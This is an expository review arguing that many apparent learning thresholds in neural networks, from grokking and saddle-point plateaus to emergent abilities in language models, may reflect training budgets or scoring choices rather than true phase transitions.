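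But the theory describes equilibrium, and its curves are plotted against noise or data, not training steps. It has no formula for the delay, and Rubin and colleagues note that one of their approximations removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory still implies a delay, because S has a barrier between its minima. If a neuron has to cross a barrier of height 0.1 in S, the wait includes a factor of e^(0.1d), which is about 3 million for d = 150 and 10 trillion for d = 300. With a fixed training budget, large networks would stay in the old state well past the true transition. Each tenfold increase in training would move the apparent threshold slightly closer to the true transition, but not beyond it.

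In the second explanation, there is no barrier. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorisation to a liquid that cools so fast that it becomes a glass, and generalisation to the slow relaxation that follows. They measured the entropy of a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. Generalising settings took up far more volume than the memorising ones that ordinary training finds, and the volume did not shrink at any point between memorisation and generalisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition.

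That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which describes the weights with only two numbers. Two regions can have similar loss and accuracy while a barrier separates them in the full space of weights. Also, Rubin and colleagues followed single neurons as the data or noise changed, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed whole networks with half of the table as training data. If neurons switch one at a time, a network might improve without passing through a bottleneck in its overall entropy.

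In the glass account, a memorising network should eventually generalise if it is trained for long enough, wherever generalising solutions take up more volume than memorising ones, and a better algorithm should shorten the wait. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser from their sampling method that learned modular addition about as quickly as AdamW, with almost no delay between memorising and generalising. It often found solutions with large weights, so shrinking weights can't be the only route to generalisation.

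Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, looked for glassy behaviour during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67 and measured how far the weights moved over 20-epoch intervals. This distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 in the first hundred epochs and to 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. They also split runs into copies and gave each copy tiny random disturbances. Copies split at the start drifted apart, while copies split after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. They compare this to ageing in glass.

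Chan and colleagues also found that once the network had memorised its training data, the weights moved along a nearly straight path. Steady downhill movement would produce such a path, and small steps along the same slope would also keep the copies similar. This seems a simpler explanation than confinement to a narrow channel, which is how Chan and colleagues interpret the path. The networks probably had a downhill route all along, because they still generalised after about 3,000 epochs even though training used every example at each step and the added noise was only 0.00001 per weight.

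To make networks generalise sooner, Chan and colleagues borrowed the swap move from simulations of glass. Whenever a layer's path became too straight, their method swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights in that layer, and undid the swap if the loss rose above its value at the start of training. Networks then generalised after about 650 epochs. Large random noise also sped up generalisation. The experiment shows that a disturbed network can reach a generalising solution. But swapping weights could change where training ends, so the result doesn't establish that the undisturbed network was trapped.

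Comparing several training budgets would help to separate the accounts. If a first-order transition sets the threshold, sweeps started from memorising and from generalising networks should approach the same value as the budget grows. The gap Varma and colleagues found between 1,000 and 2,000 examples is a natural place to try this, since they saw networks still improving after millions of epochs.

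### Thresholds in where training ends

The two sweeps may also never meet. Training can have a real threshold where the best solution doesn't change. Montanari and Wang's single neuron is the clearest case. Below about 6.0 examples per dimension, gradient descent from random weights does not find the hidden direction in a large system, although a method designed for the task needs only about 0.5. The data therefore contain enough information well below the threshold, and training fails because of the path it takes.

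If training were stuck in a metastable state, repeating a sweep over the number of examples with larger training budgets would show the threshold settling at a fixed value, as it would if the best solution itself changed there. Starting some of the neurons at the hidden direction would distinguish the two cases. If those neurons stayed there with 5 examples per dimension, while neurons started from random weights never reached it, then the threshold of 6.0 examples per dimension would be a limit on what this training method can find from a random start.

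## Sudden learning without a phase transition

A loss curve can stay flat for thousands of steps and then drop, as if the network had crossed a threshold. Smooth equations can produce the same curve without a phase transition, and the network doesn't need to cross a barrier, as it would to leave a metastable state. It only has to start near a saddle, where the slope of the loss is almost zero, and have its distance from the saddle grow by a steady percentage each step.

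### One mode in a two-layer network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the simplest case. The network has two layers of weights and no ReLU or other nonlinearity. It learns modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. A mode's strength, s, is how strongly the two patterns are correlated in the training data. With suitable data and starting weights, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

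For a single mode, call the incoming weight u and the outgoing weight v. The loss is ½(s − uv)², and gradient descent with small steps gives

τ du/dt = v(s − uv), τ dv/dt = u(s − uv),

where τ is now one over the learning rate, not a relaxation time. When both weights are zero, both slopes are zero, so a network that started exactly there would never learn. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if u and v grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

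Weights that start equal stay equal. Their product a = uv, which is the amount of the mode the network has learned, then follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ. Growth slows as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

Setting a = s/2 gives the half-way time, (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The rise from 10% to 90% of s takes (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s. With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the half-way time is about 3.5τ:

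| Time | Amount learned, a | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1τ | 0.007 | 99% |
| 2τ | 0.052 | 90% |
| 3τ | 0.29 | 51% |
| 4τ | 0.75 | 6% |
| 5τ | 0.96 | 0.2% |

In the first 2τ, a grows about fifty-fold while the loss falls by only a tenth. The same growth continues through 3τ, by which time a is large enough to affect the loss substantially.

A mode of strength 0.1 with the same starting value is half learned at about 23τ. If the network is learning both modes and training stops at 10τ, the network will have learned all of the strong one but only 7% of the weak one. An experimenter testing for the two skills would find one present and one absent. The total loss would be below 1% of its starting value, so the run would appear to have converged.

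With many modes of different strengths, a fixed training time produces an apparent threshold in s. The half-learned point is at s = 0.28 after training for 10τ and at s = 0.012 after 100τ. The network also has a real limit if it has fewer hidden units than modes, because it then learns only as many of the strongest modes as it has hidden units, however long it trains.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The formula was a reasonable approximation for a linear network and for one with a smooth nonlinearity, though they warn that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

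### How sharp the rise can become

One could fairly argue that such a change is a transition. In the example with s = 1, the rise takes 2.2τ, nearly two-thirds as long as the wait before the half-way point. A smaller a₀ lengthens the wait but doesn't change how long the rise takes. So if we measure time in units of the wait, the curve approaches a perfect step as a₀ goes to zero.

Two-layer networks approach this limit very slowly, because the wait grows only as the logarithm of 1/a₀. For the rise to take 1% of the wait, a₀ would have to be about 10^(−191). Multiplying three weights together instead of two makes the rise sharper much sooner. The table uses equal starting weights, s = 1 and times in units of τ:

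| Starting value of each weight | Wait, two weights | Rise ÷ wait | Wait, three weights | Rise ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.96 | 9.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.48 | 99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.32 | 999 | 0.002 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds for networks with smooth nonlinearities. Suppose the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest start with weights of ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle doesn't depend on ε when r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. Adding layers with ordinary initial weights doesn't change the exponent. Simulations with one to six layers of small initial weights agreed closely with the theory.

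The theory requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs. It also shows that separate skills do not always produce separate drops, because in a network with a single output, all the features of the target that contribute to this correlation begin to grow at the same time.

Calling these changes "transitions" is defensible if the writer states which quantity is going to a limit and shows that the rise gets shorter relative to the wait before it. Only the timing becomes sharp, not the long-run behaviour, since the network reaches the same final state from every positive a₀.

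The limit can involve the size of the system. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), a network's overlap with its target starts at about 1/√N, where N is the input dimension, and then grows exponentially. The wait therefore grows as log N, and the rise looks sharper in larger systems. But this is still a change in when the network learns, not in what it eventually learns. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved results about longer sequences of plateaus and drops for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but deeper networks remain an open problem.

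The Bayesian transitions in the toy model of superposition come from singular learning theory, which tracks the number of examples instead of training steps. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, says that connecting the two takes "some hand-waving".

### What sets the length of a plateau

Experiments on small transformers show that the wait before sudden learning depends heavily on the training data. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on sequences of T items, each a list of d random numbers. The correct output was a fixed linear function of the last item, so a network had to learn both the function and which item to use.

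In their simplified model, the network takes a weighted average of the T items, with attention weights that start out equal. The relevant item therefore gets only 1/T of the attention, and the network learns the function slowly. It can't learn where to attend until it has learned part of the function. After that, progress on either one speeds up the other. Near the start, both grow at a rate of about 1/(T√d), so this slow period lasts roughly T√d times a logarithm.

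Simulations of the simplified model matched this closely, with a wait proportional to T^0.99 d^0.49. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the wait grew as T^0.80 d^1.29. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made the wait substantially longer.

Repetition shortened the wait. In the simplified model, showing the relevant item B times in each sequence divided the wait by about B. Making the same item the relevant one in a fraction p of the examples also helped, even on test data without repetition. For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the theory predicts a wait about a quarter as long. This advantage is temporary, because the network takes longer to finish learning the function for the other items.

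Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to recall associations. Each sequence contained pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and the network had to supply its partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs multiplied that time by nearly five. In a sweep with a fixed training budget, the network would handle only up to some maximum number of pairs. If the power law continued, ten times the budget would multiply that maximum by about 2.8.

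On this task, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples made it appear up to twice as soon. After the same amount of training, a network trained on repetitive data could therefore have the ability while one trained on varied data seemed to lack it. But with too much repetition, networks learned shortcuts such as choosing the most frequent partner, and in some runs test accuracy began to rise only late in training.

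*Marginals Before Conditionals*, whose critical learning rate depended on a 50,000-step budget, also measured plateaus. In its task, each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector specifies which is correct. A network that ignores the selector can at best spread its prediction evenly over the K answers, which gives a loss of log K, while one that uses the selector can reach a loss of zero.

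The loss of the transformer, which had about 600,000 weights, reached log K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for hundreds or thousands more, and then dropped to nearly zero. The plateau was within a few percent of log K for K from 3 to 36. Its length depended on the number of examples, not K. With 10,000 examples it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36, and with 20,000 it lasted about 3,950. As the number of examples increased from 3,000 to 36,000, the length rose from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power 1.19.

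These figures are rough, since most come from a single seed. In the experiments with three seeds, the standard deviation was between 22% and 71% of the mean. For K = 20 with 20,000 examples and the usual settings, the paper reports waits of 3,200, 3,950 and 8,700 steps in different places. In a separate comparison of architectures, the exponent for transformers was 1.70.

The uncertainty matters for one run whose loss was still on its plateau of log 200 after 100,000 steps. The run had 200,000 examples, two selectors and 200 possible answers per string. Extrapolating from 36,000 examples gives a plateau of about 67,000 steps with an exponent of 1.19, and about 160,000 with an exponent of 1.70. The paper attributes the failure to the size of the dataset, but the run may only have needed more time.

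A two-layer linear network also stayed at log K on the original task, for 30,000 steps. According to the paper, this is because a linear network can't combine the string and the selector as the task requires. If so, no amount of training would help. The loss curves of these two failures would look much the same.

Learning may continue even after the error curve flattens at a low value. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) tracked a very small network trained on 100 examples for two million steps. After an early plateau, the network changed slowly near the best solution, then eventually moved to one that overfitted the data. Stopping the run while the network was near the best solution would have given a misleadingly good result.

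### When a higher learning rate lengthens the wait

In the one-mode model, the wait is inversely proportional to the learning rate. *Marginals Before Conditionals* reports a wait of 2,100 steps at a rate of 0.0003. Raising the rate to 0.002 should have cut the wait to about 315 steps, but it rose to 7,550, and at 0.005 the run did not converge.

The runs with three seeds mostly support this. For K = 20, the mean wait was 5,750 steps at a rate of 0.002 and 30,300 at 0.003. For K = 5 and K = 10, the waits were longest at the middle of the three rates tested, so the increase wasn't steady. All of them were still longer than the single-seed waits at 0.001.

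The proposed cause is noise from training on random batches. At K = 20, the plateau was a saddle with a curvature of about 2.8 in the steepest upward direction and −0.005 in the steepest downward one. Noise that mostly pushes the weights along the steep directions could keep the network from following the slight downward slope. The paper also treats the result as evidence against a barrier, since more noise should help a network cross one.

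Changing the batch size gave weaker support. The network needed 742,000 training examples to leave the plateau with batches of 32, 410,000 with batches of 128 or 256, and 512,000 with batches of 512. One seed per setting isn't enough to establish differences of this size. Large steps might also disturb the network by overshooting in the steep directions, even without noise. Training on the whole dataset at every step, at several learning rates, would distinguish the two explanations.

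Whatever the cause, raising the learning rate does not replace training for longer. The sum of the learning rates is a poor measure of progress here, because the runs with higher learning rates had a larger sum and were still on the plateau. The number of steps alone can also mislead. Training needed 23,200 steps with batches of 32 and 1,000 with batches of 512, so with a budget of 10,000 steps, only the larger batches would have appeared to work.

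### Steps on a logarithmic axis

Many plots of grokking show training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase has the same width. This makes late changes look brief. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the rise from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 took 90% of the run, but it fills only a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

A reader of Liam Carroll's series of online posts about singular learning theory asked him whether grokking could be one of the theory's transitions, given that the supposedly sudden change often takes up most of the training time and is often plotted on a logarithmic axis. Carroll replied that the network is in different phases before and after grokking, but that what happens during the long stretch between them is an interesting question. In this theory, a discontinuity concerns which solutions have the most probability, so it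 doesn't imply that training moves between them quickly.

A logarithmic axis can make a plateau appear where there is none. Suppose accuracy follows 1 − e^(−t/100,000), where t is the training step. Accuracy rises fastest at the first step and slows from then on. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000, however, the curve stays below 1% for the entire left half, passes 10% near step 10,500 and reaches 90% near step 230,000, so it looks like a long wait followed by a sudden improvement.

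Logarithmic axes are useful for comparing waits of very different lengths, but the length of the rise divided by the length of the wait is a better measure of suddenness. *Marginals Before Conditionals* describes its networks as learning in a "collective snap", and counts a string as solved when the network gets at least 80% of its answers right. For K = 10, the share of solved strings rose from under 5% to over 80% between about steps 1,400 and 2,400, a rise 54% as long as the wait. For K = 20, the figure was 43%. The second dataset was twice as large, so the rise may become more sudden as datasets grow, but two single-seed runs are too few to tell.

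The 80% cut-off also makes the change look more sudden. At K = 20, none of the 200 sampled strings counted as solved at step 2,900, but average accuracy had already reached 19%, compared with 5% for a network that ignores the selector. At step 3,800, average accuracy was 51%, but only 1.5% of strings counted as solved.

### Progress before the loss drops

In the one-mode model, *a* grows steadily from the first step, so anyone who could measure it could predict the drop in loss. Researchers call this hidden progress. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves an extreme version for a simplified network. If the output layer starts small enough, the loss stays within 1% of its starting value for an arbitrarily long time, even though the network learns the relevant features early on, in a time that doesn't depend on the length of the plateau.

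*Marginals Before Conditionals* measured hidden progress by running the network twice on the same examples, the second time with the selectors shuffled. If the network ignores the selectors, shuffling them doesn't change the loss. The gap between the two losses became detectable before the loss dropped, on average by about half the waiting time. In one run with K = 20, the gap appeared near step 2,750 and the loss dropped near step 8,700.

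The definitions guarantee some of this lead. The paper counts the gap as detectable once it exceeds 0.1, but dates the drop to when the loss has fallen by half, a fall of 1.5 for K = 20. With shuffled selectors, the average loss can't be much below log K, so the gap is always at least about as large as the fall in loss so far. A fairer comparison would date the drop to when the loss first falls 0.1 below log K.

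Even so, the measure could help classify a run that ended on its plateau. A gap that was still growing at the last step would show that the network had started to use the selector and that the run was unfinished. A gap of zero would be harder to interpret, because successful runs also have no gap early in the plateau. Some measures show progress later than others. Disabling any one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) raised the loss by little more than 0.02 before the drop, while disabling the most important head during the drop raised it by 1.72 at K = 20.

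A measure that tracks the growth directly can also give a rough forecast. For the weak mode in the earlier example, a is 0.0048 at 8τ and 0.0069 at 10τ. Extrapolating this exponential growth gives an estimate that the mode will be half learned at about 20τ; the true value is 23τ. An experimenter could use such an estimate to choose the length of the next run. Between 8τ and 10τ, the total loss falls by only 0.04% of its starting value, which would be invisible on an ordinary plot.

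However, Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can usually derive such measures only after an ability has appeared. Shuffling the selectors worked because the task's designer knew that the network would have to use them. For an unfamiliar ability, an experimenter may first need a successful run to learn what to measure, and can then measure it in the runs that seemed to fail.

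## Emergent abilities and model size

The most widely debated thresholds in deep learning are the model sizes above which language models seem to gain an ability, passing a test that smaller models fail. Many of the comparisons behind these thresholds used a fixed training budget, giving every model the same amount of text, so some of the small models may have failed only because their training stopped too early.

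### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Size usually means the number of parameters, or weights. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. The paper describes this kind of change as a phase transition.

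The definition doesn't mention training time. Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against parameters and computation but not against training data, because many model families used the same number of training examples at every size. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, where a token is a word or part of one. Using this formula, their figures for GPT-3 give about 300 billion tokens for both the 13-billion-parameter and the 175-billion-parameter versions.

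Results from another pair of models suggest that the size threshold depends on the number of training tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. DeepMind's Gopher clearly beat guessing with 280 billion parameters, and its Chinchilla did so with 70 billion. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, so Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters, must have been trained on about four times as many tokens. But the comparison includes no Gopher model with 70 billion parameters, so it can't show that the extra tokens lowered the threshold.

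Wei and colleagues wrote that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that longer training on larger datasets might bring out more abilities at the same size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better data and a better architecture might explain the difference.

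### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability q, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^20:

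| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on a 20-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 accuracy halves its errors, but its score only reaches 12%. According to Quanta Magazine, when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems digit by digit, larger models got steadily more digits right.

Wei and colleagues had already seen a similar effect. On six tasks where small models scored close to chance, the loss on the correct answers was falling as the models grew. They still thought that scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because some were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

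Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, turned the scoring argument into a formula. They measured how often a model's top-ranked token is the correct one, using 24 models from four families. The logarithm of that share shrank towards zero as a power of model size S, so the probability of getting N tokens right in a row is

P = exp(−C N S^(−α)),

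where C and α are constants. They conclude that longer answers make the rise sharper. On a logarithmic size axis, however, their formula gives a rise of the same width for every N. Going from 10% to 90% always takes a factor of 21.9^(1/α) in size, and a longer answer only moves the rise towards larger models.

The increase in model size needed to raise all-or-nothing accuracy from 10% to 90% depends on the scaling exponent α. Measured values of α on ordinary text are below 0.1, so the rise would take more than a 20-trillion-fold increase in size. A rise within a tenfold increase needs an α of about 1.3. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore hide early progress, but it produces a sudden jump only on tasks where accuracy per token is already improving quickly.

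### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained when they used a different score. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. For each benchmark, models of all three sizes fell on the same curve.

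Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues also tried continuous scores for the two exams, and the change at 2.2 remained. They used the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. The Brier score can improve even if the model learns nothing about the questions. With four equally common answers, a model that always chooses A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% has 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model can distinguish right answers from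 wrong ones.

The reported results for the maths problems include no continuous score. These problems have multi-step answers, where all-or-nothing scoring is most likely to hide gradual progress, so the evidence for a jump is weaker.

Du and colleagues use the loss to explain thresholds in size. If all models train on the same number of tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

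where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that many tokens. An ability that appears at a loss of η therefore appears at a size of

N* = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Even if the loss threshold η is fixed, the size threshold N* depends on the number of training tokens because L∞ does. Suppose η is 2.2 and α is 0.3. If longer training lowers L∞ from 1.9 to 1.8, N* falls by a factor of 2.6.

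Their experiments show such a shift. Besides the longer runs, they trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate schedule. All 28 stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, which would put the threshold above 6 billion parameters. They report that all three model sizes in the longer runs improved once the loss fell below 2.2, so the threshold there was at or below the smallest size, 1.5 billion. The longer runs also used larger batches and, for the smallest model, a lower peak learning rate, but the roughly sixfold increase in training seems the most likely cause of the difference.

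### Scoring and stopping

The scoring method and the point at which training stops can each produce a false threshold, and they have different remedies. If a model has converged and gets 90% of tokens right, more training will not raise its 12% accuracy on long answers, but scoring each token will show what it can do. If a model is still on a plateau when training stops, the probability it gives to the right answer has barely changed, so it will fail on every metric. Only more training can show whether it would have learned.

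Much of the debate has been about scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues object only to calling an ability unpredictable because of all-or-nothing scores, not to the scores themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested, and gives the choice of score as the reason. Even with an agreed continuous score, researchers would still need to know whether the small models had finished learning.

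### One run at each size

A typical plot of ability against size has one training run per size. The experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used many more:

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, tested at twice the longest training length | 1–8 layers, or 4 layers at eight widths | 250 | up to 10,000 steps |
| Addition, tested at length 40 after training on lengths up to 35 | 1–12 layers, or 6 layers at seven widths | 200 | up to 30,000 steps |
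| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters | 80 (20 for some of the larger models) | 2 or 5 passes through the data |
| Turning English statements into questions | 3–6 layers | 80 | 600,000 steps |

For MMLU, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained model to random values, then trained the whole model on a mix of news text and exam questions.

On all four tasks, the results fell into two clusters at some settings. On the addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain model size, while the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Individual seeds could show either pattern. On the counting task, performance jumped sharply with size for seed 93 but rose in a nearly straight line for seed 205.

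Training only one model at each size can easily mislead. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. With one run at each, there is a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. This pattern looks like a sharp threshold, but repeating the experiment could place the threshold between any two adjacent sizes.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, such as the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the scoring did not cause them. The loss on ordinary text had a single peak across seeds, while the loss on MMLU formed clusters. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that pre-training loss predicts ability, since runs with similar losses on ordinary text can differ on a particular test.

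Some of the failed runs may have needed more training. The researchers trained the models on the counting and addition tasks until they converged on the training data, but grokking can happen long after that. In the MMLU comparison, the larger models also received more training, with five passes through the data instead of two. When 10% of the data was exam questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters, while those with 1.5 billion all reached about chance or better.

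### When Pythia models learn to repeat a sequence

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at when each training run acquired an ability. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps.

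The main test was a single prompt containing a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last item. A model passed if it ranked the missing item as the most likely next token. For each run that passed at the end of training, Baherwani and colleagues searched the checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart, for the first one that passed. They recorded its training step as the run's acquisition time.

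Acquisition times varied widely between seeds of the same size, and larger models learned earlier on average. All ten seeds passed at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes some seeds passed and others had not done so by step 143,000. The probability of the correct token jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so the suddenness did not come from an all-or-nothing score. (Smooth equations can produce such a jump within a run, as the two-layer network near a saddle did.)

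Like Kataria's fit, the averages leave out the censored runs, all of which were at 70 million parameters or below. The difference between sizes may therefore be larger than the averages suggest.

Even when all ten seeds at a given size pass, the true success rate at that size could also be well below 100%. If it were 74%, all ten would pass about 5% of the time. The result depends on the prompt too. In a later check with several copying prompts, only seven of the ten seeds with 410 million parameters passed on all of them.

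The team found the same pattern on three other tests, though at different stages of training. Even small models soon learned to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, but with most random seeds, models of around 124 million parameters still could not identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Neither result fits the idea that abilities emerge at a single model size.

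### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the models. Each attention head has an attention pattern, a table of how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. In the repetition task, one useful head attends to the previous token and another to the item to copy. Before the model acquires the ability, both heads spread their attention almost evenly.

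To test whether these patterns were what the model lacked, the team took the first checkpoint that passed and the one just before it:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose.
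3. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all their patterns at once.

With these attention patterns, the earlier checkpoint did almost as well as the later one. The rest of its network could already use the information, so its own attention patterns had limited its performance.

The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. More importantly, the experiment covers only runs that were about to succeed. It doesn't show that the small models that failed were equally close to success.

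Experiments with small transformers on artificial tasks address that question more directly. In one task, every output bit depended on eight of 16 input bits, and the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. The team calls some settings "unlearnable", but tested this with only 10,000 steps. When they added a fixed bias that steered each attention head towards the right bits, a network of the same size learned the task in under 1,000 steps. This suggests that the network had enough capacity for the rest of the task. To show that its own weights could also represent the attention pattern, the team would need to remove the bias after training and see whether the network kept or recovered its performance.

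Results on the artificial tasks also suggest why larger models learn sooner. At a fixed head size, more attention heads consistently lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues propose that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the pattern. Adding layers did not help on the task with input bits, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps at a setting that a single layer could reliably learn.

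### A race between learning and stopping

If larger models only learn sooner, a threshold in size is the result of a race between acquisition time and training budget. Suppose the average wait is 40,000 steps for a model with 160 million parameters and is inversely proportional to size. With the same chance of success at every step, the formula from the earlier sweeps, P = 1 − exp(−T/τ), gives these shares of successful seeds:

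| Parameters | Average wait | 14,300 steps | 143,000 steps | 1,430,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 457,000 | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| 31 million | 206,000 | 7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 70 million | 91,000 | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| 160 million | 40,000 | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| 410 million | 16,000 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The waits are invented, but the column for 143,000 steps resembles what Baherwani and colleagues saw, with mixed results in small models and near-certain success from 160 million parameters up. Half the seeds succeed at about 310 million parameters with the shortest budget, 31 million with the middle one and 3 million with the longest. In this example, models of every size gain the ability eventually.

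It is unknown whether the real models behave this way, because nobody trained the failed Pythia runs beyond step 143,000. A run that had not passed by then might have passed soon after, or never.

### Too small or too slow

The rival explanation is that small models lack the capacity for some abilities, which is certainly true for some tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that a problem with many sequential steps may need a model with at least as many layers as steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and argues that such limits make some emergent abilities real.

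In the counting task from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, none of the 250 one-layer runs generalised to longer sequences at any width tested, although nearly all answers at the training lengths were correct. With two layers at the standard width, about 75% of seeds succeeded. If the one-layer networks were only slow, the second layer must have cut the average time to generalise more than 100-fold, since otherwise a few of the one-layer runs should have succeeded. A limit on what one layer can do seems more likely, although none of these runs lasted longer than 10,000 steps.

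The Pythia result is harder to explain by a lack of capacity. When some seeds of a given size pass and others fail, a model of that size can clearly represent a solution to the prompt. Capacity could still matter indirectly. *Random Scaling* suggests that abilities compete for room in a small model, so a network that has used its weights for other things might never learn to repeat a sequence, however long it trains.

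In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) uses a simple model of learning to separate two sources of error. Permanent error comes from patterns the network can never represent, while other error comes from patterns it could represent but has not yet learned. If longer training restores progress, Wang takes this as evidence of a temporary bottleneck.

The direct experiment is to train new Pythia models with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters for 143,000, 429,000 and 1,430,000 steps, with the learning-rate schedule set in advance for each length. With many seeds, the share that succeeds at each length would distinguish slow learning from an inability to learn. Suppose half the seeds succeed within 143,000 steps. If the rest are only slow, with the same chance of success at every step, 87.5% of all seeds should succeed in three times as many steps and 99.9% in ten times as many. If the rest can never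 learn, the share should stay at 50%. An intermediate result could mean that some seeds are stuck, or that the time to success varies more than a constant chance per step would predict.

In a second experiment, researchers could train a model that failed to learn the ability on many repeated sequences until it learned it, then resume training on ordinary text. If the model kept the ability without a higher loss on that text, too little capacity would be an unlikely reason for the original failure. If it always lost the ability again, longer training on ordinary text would be unlikely to help.

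### Why parameter count misleads

Even without repeated runs, comparisons between published models show the problem with ranking them by size. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested 20 models on 100 questions about Korean dates, ages and customs. Each question needed up to seven steps of reasoning. EXAONE3.5, with 32 billion parameters, averaged only 1%. Qwen2.5, with 14 billion, did better, which Son and colleagues attribute to its training on three times as many tokens.

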